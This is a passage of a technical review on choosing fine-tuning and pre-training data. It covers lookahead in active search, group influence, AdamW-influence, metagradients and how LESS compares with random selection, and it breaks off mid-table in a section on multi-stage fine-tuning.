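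Greedy search checks the independent item first and then one of the linked pair, for an expected 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 targets. Starting with a linked item is better, despite its lower immediate value, because the result helps decide which item to check next. If it is a target, the other linked item is certain to be one too, and if not, the search moves to the independent item. The expected total is 2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

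Looking two steps ahead solves this case, but a rule that looks a fixed number of steps ahead cannot distinguish a linked group of that size from a much larger one. Garnett and colleagues use this to prove that a search with a longer lookahead can outperform one with a shorter lookahead by an arbitrarily large factor. The computation needed for exact lookahead grows exponentially with the number of steps, so real searches rarely go beyond two or three.

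Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search*, prove that no polynomial-time search rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result. In their construction, a small hidden set of items encodes the location of a large group of targets, and a polynomial-time search is extremely unlikely to find that set. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) extends this result to searches in which each additional find of the same kind is worth less. Diminishing returns therefore do not make greedy search safe, since an early query can still reveal where many later rewards are.

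The worst case is a poor guide to typical problems, so Jiang and colleagues also built a practical rule called efficient nonmyopic search, or ENS. For each item it could check next, ENS updates the probabilities for either answer and assumes that the search will then use all its remaining queries at once on the items most likely to be targets. This takes the whole budget into account without working through every possible sequence of answers. The table shows the average number of targets found after 500 queries. In the first task, the targets were papers from one conference in a citation network. The drug search results are averages over 120 disease-related biological targets, with two ways of describing the molecules.

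| Search task | Greedy | Two-step lookahead | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | 141 | 155 | 189 |
| Metallic glasses | 450 | 452 | 466 |
| Drug compounds, first description | 289 | 297 | 303 |
| Drug compounds, second description | 255 | 261 | 276 |

ENS found the most targets in all four comparisons, but greedy search found at least 92% as many in three of them. In the fourth, on the citation network, greedy search found only 75% as many. ENS trailed both greedy search and two-step lookahead there for the first 80 queries because it was exploring, so stopping the comparison at that point would have led to the wrong choice of method.

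Looking ahead also requires a good model of how the items are related. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) notes that nonmyopic rules depend crucially on the model being correct, and leaves open how to make them robust when the model is wrong. If the model in the three-item example had linked the wrong items, a search that started with one of them would have given up immediate value without any later gain.

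### Do summed scores predict the effect of a group?

Interactions between examples matter for selection only if they are large in real data. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether adding up classical influence scores predicts the effect of removing a whole group of examples. They used logistic regression on five datasets, including hospital records, spam and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they formed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained without each one. They chose many groups of similar examples to make the sum as inaccurate as possible.

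The summed scores ranked the groups very well, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. For groups written by individual crowdworkers in a language dataset, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.86. The sums were often far from the actual size of the effect, and they usually underestimated the effect of removing a group. Redundancy explains this pattern. The calendar paraphrases, for example, matter as a group, although removing any one of them has almost no effect. For the same reason, Koh and colleagues note that the sums tend to overestimate the benefit of adding a group, which is the direction that matters in data selection.

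They could not fully explain why the rankings were so good. Using artificial data, they constructed groups whose summed influence had the wrong sign, so the agreement must depend on properties of the real datasets. They also left open whether the agreement holds for neural networks.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, study a harder task, which is to find the group whose removal changes the result most. In linear regression, they calculate exactly how copies interact. Let h be an example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the example pulls the model's prediction towards its own label. Removing all c copies has

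c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. With four copies and a leverage of 0.2, this is 16, although adding up the separate effects would suggest 4. A group of similar examples can therefore be the most influential in the dataset even if none of its members ranks near the top. Effects can also cancel, so that removing the two highest-ranked examples together changes the result less than removing one of them.

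These failures occur even when each example's separate effect is known exactly, so more accurate per-example scores would not prevent them. Recalculating every score after each pick helps. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, it improved results on real datasets, including with neural networks. However, it takes more computation, and they describe it as only a partial solution.

The two papers are compatible. A score can rank 1,700 varied groups well overall but still put the wrong group first, and selection depends on the top of the ranking. Hu and colleagues also question testing summed scores by retraining on random subsets. Top-k selection tends to collect clusters of similar examples, which a random subset rarely contains in full. A developer who keeps 5% of a pool also removes 95% of it, far more than the 25% in the largest groups that Koh and colleagues tested.

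### Are fine-tuning examples redundant or complementary?

None of these experiments fine-tuned a language model, so they show how sets of examples can behave but not how common each kind of interaction is in fine-tuning data. Xia and colleagues and *ZGCM-1* reported gains from discarding part of the pool, and the discarded examples could have been redundant. But they may instead have been harmful, and comparing the selected data with the whole pool cannot separate these explanations.

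A more direct test would take two groups of examples, A and B, and fine-tune one model without either, one with A, one with B, and one with both. If F is the resulting fall in target loss relative to the model without either, the interaction is

F(A and B) − F(A) − F(B)

A negative result indicates that the groups are redundant, and a positive result indicates that they are complementary. The groups might be refusals of dangerous requests and helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous. All four runs would need the same total amount of training, for example by filling the gaps with neutral data, because the effect of a longer run could otherwise look like an interaction. If random variation is independent between runs, measuring the interaction as precisely as the difference between two models takes four times as many runs in total.

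The theorems about choosing which labels to collect do not automatically apply to fine-tuning examples, which already have responses. BALD's score comes from uncertainty about an unseen label, and that uncertainty is gone once the response is known. A query in active search is valuable partly because its answer affects the next choice, but a developer selecting fine-tuning data can read the entire pool before choosing anything. The developer is still uncertain about how training on a set will change the model.

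The 63% guarantee applies to monotone submodular functions, and there is no general reason to expect the fall in target loss to be one. Some examples raise the target loss, so the function is not monotone. The refusal and the helpful answer in the table are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, so it is not submodular either. A developer can instead maximise a function that meets both conditions, such as how well the selected examples cover the pool, and greedy selection will then achieve at least 63% of the best possible coverage. That guarantee extends to the trained model only as far as coverage predicts the model's behaviour.

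The problem that Zhao and colleagues found could still appear in fine-tuning if a developer scored examples by a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the target set records only whether the model's most likely response to a dangerous request is a refusal. A training example that raised the probability of a particular refusal from 10% to 15%, without making it the most likely response, would score zero. The loss on that refusal would fall from 2.30 to 1.90, so the example would receive a positive loss-based score. Loss is therefore better than a yes-or-no outcome for scoring small steps towards a behaviour, but an example would still score zero if its benefit depended on another example not yet in the training set.

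## Do scores that look further ahead choose better data?

A score that looks further ahead captures more of an example's effect, but it requires predicting more of the training run, and the errors accumulate. When researchers approximated distant effects, scores that looked a few steps ahead often chose data at least as well as full-run scores. Longer horizons did beat single steps in experiments that computed distant effects exactly, but few experiments have tested this directly.

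### Following an example's effect through AdamW

Deng and colleagues study this trade-off most directly. They adapt the multi-step formula to AdamW by tracking an example's effect on the optimizer's two running averages as well as on the parameters.

Their method, AdamW-influence, first calculates how removing the example's gradient at one step would change all three quantities. For each later step, it calculates how the changed parameters would alter the batch's gradient and, in turn, the averages and the next update. One backward pass over a recorded run gives the result for every example. This takes about three times the computation and memory of the plain-gradient version. Full gradients of language models are too large for the method, so Deng and colleagues repeat it on ten small random samples of the parameters and average the scores.

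To test the scores, they retrained models, skipping one example each time, and compared the measured ranking of examples with the estimated one. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the two rankings.

| Model | Learning rate | Plain-gradient formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit network | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small digit network | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
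| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000002 | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The plain-gradient formula did better than AdamW-influence on digit networks trained with plain gradient steps instead of AdamW. AdamW-influence's advantage therefore comes from matching the optimizer used in training.

Accuracy also depends on how many steps remain. In GPT-2 runs with longer blocks of text, doubling the number of examples raised the step count from 48 to 96. The correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at 0.00001. On the digit networks, AdamW-influence ranked examples from the same batch almost perfectly when few steps remained, even at a learning rate of 0.001.

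### Choosing how many steps to look ahead

Deng and colleagues turn these findings into a selection rule with an adjustable horizon, K. At each training step, the rule draws a batch of candidates and estimates how much of each candidate's effect would remain K steps later. The model then trains on the highest-scoring candidates. When K = 0, the score is the same as the single-step score in GREATS, without the redundancy penalty.

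The rule accounts for how later steps change the example's effect on the parameters, but it multiplies the result by the target gradient at the current step, so it ignores how that gradient changes over the K steps. In the earlier example with a steep parameter and a flat one, B would overtake A under this rule only at K = 5, instead of after three steps.

At the other extreme, K would cover the rest of the run. A method that selects data during training can't look that far ahead, because those steps haven't happened yet. Deng and colleagues instead completed a run, scored every example over the whole run, and retrained from scratch on the best ones. They compared this offline version with the online rule in four settings. Two used digit networks, where the best K was 10 in one and 5 in the other. The other two fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with K = 2, one on Alpaca and one on Tulu 3, another public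 instruction collection. The online rule matched or beat full-run scoring in all four.

The next table gives test results for the Tulu 3 models on multilingual question answering. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Method | Full fine-tuning, half kept | Full fine-tuning, 80% kept | LoRA, half kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
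| Plain-gradient formula, online | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence over the full run, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

The short horizon clearly helped when the method kept half of the candidates, but when it kept 80%, the differences between the two AdamW versions were within the reported variation. With LoRA and half of the data kept, online scoring beat full-run scoring even when the online method assumed the wrong optimizer and the full-run method assumed the right one.

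Deng and colleagues also tried K = 2, 5, 10 and 25 on one of the digit networks. The best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Since 25 was the longest horizon tested, the best K at the lowest rate could be higher. They recommend tuning K together with the learning rate, and say that full-run scoring may still do as well or better with low learning rates, short runs or late-stage fine-tuning.

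### Are the later effects small, or badly estimated?

Short-horizon scores can choose better data than longer-horizon ones for two reasons. Later effects may be too small to change the ranking much, in which case computing them is a waste. Or they may be large but badly estimated, in which case a better method would make the longer horizon worthwhile.

Deng and colleagues favour the second explanation, and the fall in accuracy over longer distances supports it. But the link between K and the learning rate fits both explanations. Deng and colleagues argue that lower learning rates allow a longer horizon because each step adds less error. However, an example's effect also fades more slowly at a lower learning rate, so even a perfect score would need a larger K to separate examples with lasting effects from those whose effects soon disappear.

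Full-run and online scores differ in both their horizon and the training run they come from. Full-run scores come from a completed run, after which the model retrains on different data, whereas online scores are computed from the current model during training. *MathaMAGICal* found that even accurate influence scores may not carry over to another run. An offline method could therefore lose to an online one even if its scores were perfect for the run that produced them.

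The K experiment also doesn't show that looking a few steps ahead beats looking one step ahead, since the reported comparison starts at K = 2. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to change only the horizon and compute the later effects accurately. Some methods designed for long horizons come closer to meeting these conditions.

### Working backwards from the end of training

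*Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) applies optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time, to choosing training data. The model's parameters are the system, and the weights on training examples are the controls. The aim is to minimise the target loss summed over all training steps, which rewards fast learning as well as a low final loss.

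A standard theorem in the field, Pontryagin's maximum principle, gives conditions that the best weights must satisfy. For plain gradient steps, the conditions involve a vector λ, which the method computes backwards from the last step:

λ_T = ∇L_target(θ_T)

λ_t = ∇L_target(θ_t) + (I − ηH_t) λ_{t+1}

Here λ_t is the gradient of all the target losses from step t onwards. The bracket is the one from the multi-step formula. The other term adds the target loss at step t. Without that term, the recursion would measure only the effect on the final loss, as Hara and colleagues' backward pass does. An example's score is

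Σₜ λ_{t+1} · ∇ℓ(z;θₜ)

so examples score highly if their gradients point the same way as λ.

Adding up the losses still favors quick gains heavily. In the example, A's early lead is so large that B's total benefit overtakes A's only after 30 more steps. A developer who cares only about the finished model might therefore prefer to measure the final loss alone.

Gu and colleagues can't run this calculation over a whole pre-training run, so they approximate it with a 160-million-parameter model and 160,000 texts. They start from five checkpoints, follow training for 100 steps from each, and average the scores. They then train a small language model to predict the scores from the text and use it to rate the whole corpus. The target set is LIMA, which contains 1,030 instructions with high-quality responses.

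They used the ratings to choose 50 billion tokens from a pool of 125 billion. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached the same average benchmark accuracy with half the training computation it needed on randomly chosen data. Selection took about a ninth of the computation of a full training run. Counting this reduces the speed-up for a single model from 2.0 to about 1.6, but several models can share the selected data.

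They also tested how much of the gain came from the 100-step horizon:

| Selection method | Starting checkpoints | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | None | 43.2 |
| Classical influence function | A trained model | 43.0 |
| 1-step horizon | Steps 10,000 to 50,000 | 44.6 |
| 100-step horizon | Step 50,000 only | 44.0 |
| 100-step horizon | Steps 50,000 to 100,000 | 43.4 |
| 100-step horizon | Steps 10,000 to 50,000 | 45.0 |

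The one-step version gained 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for the full method. The 0.4-point difference could partly reflect random variation between runs. Using later checkpoints lowered performance by 1.6 points, so the stage of training mattered more than the horizon. The small model was slightly better at predicting one-step scores than 100-step scores, which may have hidden some of the benefit of looking further ahead.

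*BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small scoring model to assign weights to training texts. A second small model trains on the weighted texts, and the scoring model then adjusts the weights to lower the second model's loss on held-out text. Repeating this lets the weights respond to many training steps. MATES, by contrast, measures the effect of one real training step. In pre-training a billion-parameter model, BLISS reached the same performance as MATES 1.7 times as fast.

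This doesn't isolate the benefit of a longer horizon, because BLISS also learns all the weights together and doesn't use a pretrained model to predict them. BLISS's real horizon may also be shorter than its formula suggests. The formula assumes that the second model trains to convergence, so it contains an inverse Hessian, which Hao and colleagues approximate with three gradient steps. If each approximation starts from zero, it includes only the first three terms of a sum and omits the later terms, which represent longer-lasting effects.

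### Differentiating through the whole run

A metagradient is the derivative of the final target loss with respect to a choice made before or during training, such as the weight on an example. Computing it means applying the chain rule through every step of the training run. This accounts for the optimizer's running averages and uses the exact curvature, so it avoids the approximations that AdamW-influence makes to save memory. But a metagradient is exact only for tiny changes in weight, so it only approximates the effect of removing an example altogether.

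The calculation goes backwards through the run and needs the model and optimizer state at each step. Storing every state would take too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that saves a few states and repeats parts of training to recover the rest. If it divides the run into k segments and keeps dividing each segment the same way, a run of T steps requires storing roughly k log_k(T) states and doing the computation of 1 + log_k(T) training runs. For 1,000 steps and k = 10, that is about 30 stored states and four runs' worth of training steps, plus the computation of the derivatives themselves.

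Even exact metagradients can be useless. With ordinary training procedures, Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite values, because a tiny change in the data could lead to a very different change in the model. They call a procedure metasmooth if small changes to the data alter the metagradient only slightly. For an image model, they made training smoother by reordering some operations and scaling down the network's output, which slightly reduced accuracy. Without this smoothness, data can have large later effects that are impossible to predict by adding up scores for individual examples.

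In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) show how accurate the approach can be when training is smooth. They removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed and data order, and compared the results with predictions from metagradients. The average Spearman correlation was 0.96 for an image model and 0.97 for Gemma 2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. Existing methods reached 0.25 for the image model and did no better than chance for Gemma.

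These correlations are far higher than those for AdamW-influence on Llama. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap, since Deng and colleagues skipped one example at one step, which has a much smaller effect than removing 1% of the data. Still, the Gemma results show that full-run effects in fine-tuning can be predictable. This makes it more likely that bad estimates explain at least some of the poor results from long horizons.

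Metagradients can also be used to choose data. Engstrom and colleagues start with a random selection, train on it, and calculate how adding each example with a small weight at one chosen step would change the final target loss. They then take a random fraction of the pool, add a copy of each helpful example in it, and remove a copy of each harmful one. They repeat the process, so the scores reflect what the current selection already contains. The table compares their method with LESS on the LESS pool of about 270,000 examples.

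| Training data for Gemma 2B | Reasoning test (BBH) | Knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Chosen by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Chosen with metagradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The longer horizon may explain some of this advantage, but the repeated scoring may too, since LESS scores the pool once and ignores redundancy. The method also showed signs of overfitting. It adjusted a separate count for every example in the pool to fit only a handful of target samples.

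### Differentiating through part of a run

The clearest comparison of horizons is in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, by Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026). They train reward models, which score responses and learn from pairs in which a person preferred one response to the other. Their method weights examples instead of discarding them. It trains the model for one segment of the run, typically 5% to 10%, and computes exact metagradients for the target loss at the end of that segment. It then adjusts the weights and continues with the next segment.

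Driss and colleagues tested data weighting on a pool of about 30,000 human preferences, where one pass through the data took 234 steps. They compared a version that differentiated through the whole pass with one that differentiated through each step separately, and ran both for 15 passes. Each example appears once per pass, so both versions adjust its weight once per pass and differ mainly in how far ahead they look. Driss and colleagues report that differentiating through only about one step at a time "significantly harms" performance, and suggest that short horizons may explain some earlier failures of data weighting.

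In Clarke and colleagues' long runs, the short horizon did better largely because it allowed many more adjustments to the training settings. It doesn't have that advantage in this comparison of data weights. The experiment also computes the derivatives exactly at both horizons, so the longer horizon does better because it includes useful later effects. This is evidence that effects beyond the next step can be large enough to matter, at least for reward models.

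Driss and colleagues also compared their weights with methods that keep the highest-scoring examples. The pool was about 155,000 preferences from ordinary users, and the target was preferences about science, mathematics and programming. Weighting had the lowest test loss, at 0.578. TRAK, which approximates influence functions with compressed gradients, reached 0.619, classical influence functions 0.627 and TracIn 0.643. The three selection methods did best when they kept 90% of the pool.

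When TracIn kept only 10% of the pairs, the loss rose to 1.739, much worse than the 0.693 of a model that gives both responses an equal chance. In 81% of the pairs it kept, the person had preferred the shorter response, compared with 40% in the full pool. The reward model may have learned to judge responses by length, although Driss and colleagues did not show that this caused the high loss. Selecting the same share with classical influence functions also gave a loss above 1.7, so the short horizon can't be the only problem. Both methods choose examples separately and don't check what a model would learn from the whole selection.

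Weighting needs several passes before it justifies its extra computation. On a pool of 77,000 preferences, it took 58 GPU-hours to reach a loss that no method using less computation in the comparison matched. However, the developer can reuse the weights, since those learned with a 500-million-parameter model also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters. A simple rule that predicts weights from the text also worked on new examples, which suggests that long-horizon scores can transfer between runs when they capture general features of the data.

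MAGIC also requires more computation when a developer wants to know how each example affects many separate predictions, because it needs a complete backward calculation for every prediction. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* by measuring combinations of predictions and estimating the individual effects from them. They tested the method on a 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned on 2,048 text samples, with 500 test predictions.

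| Backward calculations | Correlation with retraining after removing 1% of the data |
|---|---|
| 500, one per prediction | 0.995 |
| 100, using combinations | 0.545 |
| 50, using combinations | 0.393 |

These savings therefore greatly reduce accuracy. Data selection often avoids the problem because a developer can average the target set into one loss, which needs only one backward calculation each time the weights change. Measuring refusals, over-refusals and honesty separately would take three backward calculations.

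### A longer horizon with the same target

These experiments measured loss, perplexity, or accuracy on ordinary tasks. The reward-model experiments are the closest to alignment, because developers use reward models to train assistants. Driss and colleagues' method also learned to give less weight to preferences from suspected bots. But the reward-model experiments tested how well the models predicted preferences on technical questions and expert prompts, not whether an assistant trained with them would refuse dangerous requests.

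A score with a longer horizon measures the target loss later in training, but still only on the behaviour the target set covers. If every target question were about ordinary coding, even an exact metagradient would miss the harm done by the message-copying example.

Metagradients make it easier to change the target, because the calculation works with any measure that has a usable gradient. Driss and colleagues tried this with a reward model that had to rank other language models by quality. Ordinary training gave a rank correlation of 0.541 with the ranking based on human preferences. Weighting the training examples to lower the preference loss raised the correlation to 0.565, and weighting them to improve the ranking raised it to 0.625. Training the reward model directly on the ranking gave only 0.325.

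A developer could similarly choose weights using a smooth measure of refusals and over-refusals, but a small target set would make overfitting a serious risk. When Driss and colleagues used 3,000 expert preferences as the target for their largest pool, the first few weight updates improved the test loss and later ones made it worse. With only a few dozen refusals as the target, overfitting would probably begin sooner.

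## How do these scores compare with random selection in fine-tuning?

Selecting data by gradient-based scores often yields better data than random sampling when a developer picks a small share of a large pool for one task. The advantage shrinks as the budget grows and disappears in some pools, and computing the scores can take longer than training on the whole pool. Random selection is a strong baseline because it takes no computation and keeps the variety of the pool.

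### Separating the score from the way of picking

Published methods differ in several ways at once, so it is often unclear why one beats another. LESS, for instance, combines gradient similarity with its own rule for picking examples. Nayak and colleagues tested these two parts separately. They selected 500 to 10,000 examples from a pool of about 198,000 from Tulu 2, a public instruction collection. They then trained Llama 2 7B on the selected examples for two epochs, with three runs for each method and selection size.

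One set of experiments used round-robin selection throughout and varied only the similarity measure. Round-robin selection cycles through the target examples, picking the most similar candidate left in the pool for each one, until the budget runs out. The similarity measures were based on LESS gradients, the internal features of the model to be trained (a method called RDS+), or a separate text-embedding model. RDS+ and the embedding model compare texts and don't estimate the effect of training.

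LESS gave the lowest loss on the target set in all five tasks and at every budget, while the other two methods sometimes did worse than random. The results on the actual tests were more mixed:

| Test | Target examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 81 | LESS best |
| TyDiQA (questions in nine languages) | 9 | LESS best; random often matched or beat the others |
| MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | 70 | LESS best; random often matched or beat the others |
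| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8 | RDS+ best at every budget |
| Codex (programming) | 16 | Random competitive at larger budgets |

In another set of experiments, Nayak and colleagues kept the LESS scores and changed the rule for picking examples. The original LESS rule, top-k selection, ranks candidates by their highest similarity to any target example. It did worse than the other rules on three of the five tests. The researchers suspect that it picks examples close to only some of the target examples. Round-robin selection prevents this by giving each target example an equal number of picks. Since every rule used the same scores, the scores' short horizon can't explain why top-k selection did worse.

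Round-robin worked well at small budgets. At larger budgets, it did worse than a rule that matches the selection to the target set as a whole and a rule that gives less weight to candidates with many near-copies in the pool.

Random selection was most competitive at large budgets. Nayak and colleagues prove a bound on how much higher the test loss can be after training on a random sample than after training on the subset closest to the target set. Part of the bound shrinks in proportion to B^(−1/d), where B is the budget and d is the number of dimensions used to represent each example. Intuitively, a larger random sample covers more of the pool, including the parts that resemble the target. On MMLU-Pro, the measured gap shrank as the budget grew. But LESS uses 8,192 dimensions, so raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 reduces B^(−1/d) by less than 0.04%. The theorem therefore predicts that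 the gap will shrink but not by how much, unless the examples vary in far fewer dimensions, which Nayak and colleagues consider possible.

They repeated the experiments with four newer models and with another pool, 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct. With that pool, RDS+ and the embedding model often matched or beat LESS on reasoning, programming and mathematics, though LESS still won on TyDiQA. No selection rule was consistently best. In one case, with Qwen3 4B on MMLU-Pro and the Tulu 2 pool, the model did better without fine-tuning, which a comparison with random selection alone would not have shown.

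### The pool and the size of the advantage

*Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) compares LESS with random selection on Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Pool | Test | Random | LESS | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked reasoning | MMLU | 54.28 ± 0.23 | 55.15 ± 0.53 | 53.26 |
| Worked reasoning | TyDiQA | 51.43 ± 2.79 | 62.63 ± 2.60 | 47.45 |
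| Worked reasoning | BBH | 46.23 ± 1.44 | 48.12 ± 0.37 | 43.06 |
| A second pool | MMLU | 56.36 ± 0.03 | 56.51 ± 0.14 | 55.90 |

The 11-point gain on TyDiQA is much larger than the variation between seeds, but the gain on MMLU in the second pool is negligible. Training on the whole pool gave the worst result in every row, so LESS may have helped partly by leaving out harmful data.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found no advantage for LESS. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on data selected from the unfiltered Tulu 3 pool, using top-k selection for every scoring method.

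| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Computation relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three runs | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |
| Plain gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |

The three random runs ranged from 59.4 to 60.9 on MMLU, so the difference of 0.2 between LESS and the random average is not meaningful. On BBH, LESS scored below all three random runs. The benchmark may understate how useful LESS scores are, because it used top-k selection, which performed worst of the selection rules that Nayak and colleagues tested with those scores.

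Jiao and colleagues also compared methods in pre-training, where they added randomness to the selection instead of always taking the top-scoring examples. Gradient similarity beat random selection by 0.8 points at an early stage and 0.4 points later. But scoring methods could do worse than random selection when there was too much or too little randomness. A classifier that rates the educational value of web pages did slightly better than gradient similarity at both stages and added only 7% to the computation.

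Two sets with the same number of examples can provide different amounts of training. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 of 93,000 long mathematical solutions and averaged its accuracy over eight tests.

| Selection | Tokens per epoch | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 million | 55.03 |
| LESS | 71 million | 56.98 |
| RDS+ | 85 million | 58.19 |
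| Longest solutions | 142 million | 58.73 |
| DeGMatch | 87 million | 60.73 |

LESS beat random selection by about two points, but picking the longest solutions beat random selection by nearly four. The longest solutions contained more than twice as much text as the random sample. LESS's selection was 17% longer than the random sample, so part of its advantage could come from training on more text.

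Small differences are especially hard to interpret when researchers train only one model per method. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (Humane, Cudrano and colleagues, 2025) used classical influence functions to remove 10% of LIMO, a small, carefully chosen set of mathematical solutions. After training on the rest, Llama 3 8B solved 81.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 78.4% after random removal and 77.2% with nothing removed. Random removal also beat the full dataset on all five of the paper's tests. There is no reason to expect a random tenth of the data to be harmful, so this result must reflect either chance or the benefit of slightly less training. The 2.7-point lead over random removal is therefore weak evidence that influence scores select better data. When the same scores were used to prune data for a Qwen model, no method was consistently best.

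### Selecting from millions of examples

Most of these experiments used pools of 200,000 examples or fewer, but developers of instruction-tuned models often have millions. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested nine selection methods on 5.8 million examples gathered for Tulu 2 and on a random 200,000 of those examples. The table shows the average score over seven tests after training Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples chosen for each test.

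| Method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too expensive to run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

LESS did better than random selection overall, but on programming it scored 19.6, compared with 27.0 for random selection. Choosing the examples with the highest loss did far worse than random selection, and worse still in the larger pool, probably because a larger pool contains more extreme examples. With more examples to choose from, top-k selection picks more corrupted text if the score favours it, and closer matches to the target if the score is good.

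Ivison and colleagues then chose a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tests. Balanced random selection averaged 47.5, and only RDS+ (50.9) and one embedding model (48.0) beat it. Another embedding model averaged 45.3, which is better than plain random selection (44.5) but worse than the balanced version, so whether it appears to work depends on the choice of random baseline. With 939,000 examples from the Tulu 3 pool, a plain random sample averaged 74.6, beating the official human-curated mixture, which averaged 73.3. Ivison and colleagues averaged random selection over three runs but ran the other methods only once, so differences of about a point are uncertain.

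### Comparisons at equal computation

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) measures the compute for data selection in units of forward passes, where one forward pass runs the model on one example. Computing an example's gradient takes about as much compute as three forward passes, and so does training on the example once. Scoring a pool with LESS at four checkpoints therefore takes about as much compute as training on the whole pool for four epochs. RDS+ needs one forward pass per candidate, or about a third of the compute for one epoch of training on the pool.

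LESS scoring and its warm-up run take about 2.5 million forward passes for the pool of 198,000 examples that Nayak and colleagues used. Training on 10,000 selected examples for two epochs takes 60,000, so selecting the data takes about 40 times as much computation as training on it.

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares data selection methods on 66 language tasks from the FLAN collection. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples. The gradient-based methods LESS and LoGra beat random selection at every size. They also beat methods that compare words or text embeddings. But they did only about as well as training on the full data, and choosing the examples took longer than that training, so a developer with only one task would have gained nothing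 from them. The comparison also favored the scoring methods, because the target set for each task was the test set itself.

Sun and colleagues reduce the computation needed with AirRep, a small text model trained on the results of thousands of short fine-tuning runs to predict how useful a set of examples will be. AirRep matched the gradient methods on the FLAN tasks and scores examples almost a hundred times faster. Even if a developer has to train a new AirRep model from scratch, AirRep takes less total computation than LoGra once the pool exceeds about 475,000 examples.

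Scoring takes the same amount of computation no matter how many examples the developer keeps, so it is easier to justify for large training runs. Running RDS+ on 5.8 million candidates takes about 97 times as much computation as training for two epochs on 10,000 examples, but only three times as much as two epochs on 326,000. Ivison and colleagues found that, for the same total computation, RDS+ began to beat random selection at roughly the larger of these two scales. They also cite an earlier finding by Yin and Rush that common selection methods do worse than random selection at smaller scales when the computation used for selection is counted.

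Comparing LESS with random selection at equal computation isn't always the right test. In the pool of worked reasoning, training on all the data gave worse results than training on a random part, so a developer couldn't have matched LESS by using the same computation to train on more data. Developers can also reuse LESS gradients for new targets or compute them with a smaller model. Nayak and colleagues used gradients from models with 135 million parameters to select training data for Llama 2 7B, and the selected data matched or beat random selection on all five tests.

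### Several stages of fine-tuning

All of these experiments test a model straight after training on the selected data. Yang and colleagues study what happens when fine-tuning continues on other data. In their main experiment, a model trains in turn on general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety data. At each stage, a selection method picks 25% of the candidate examples.

Their argument that selection affects later stages uses a quadratic approximation to the next stage's loss. After a training step on a batch with average gradient ḡ, that loss is

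L_next(θ − ηḡ) = L_next(θ) − η ḡ · ∇L_next(θ) + ½η² ḡ · Hḡ

where H is the Hessian of the next stage's loss. The middle term is the single-step influence of the batch, with the next stage as the target. Of two batches that lower the current loss equally, the one with the smaller value leaves the next stage with a higher loss. This holds only if the last term is about the same for both batches or the steps are small, as they usually are in fine-tuning. The argument shows that selection can harm later learning, but not that gradient selection is more likely to do so than random selection.

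The experiment is meant to show that it does. In the table, next-stage learning measures how quickly the model learns early in the next stage, and forgetting is the average drop from its best earlier scores. LHAS is Yang and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Current score | Next-stage learning | Forgetting | Current rank | Long-run rank | Reported myopia gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
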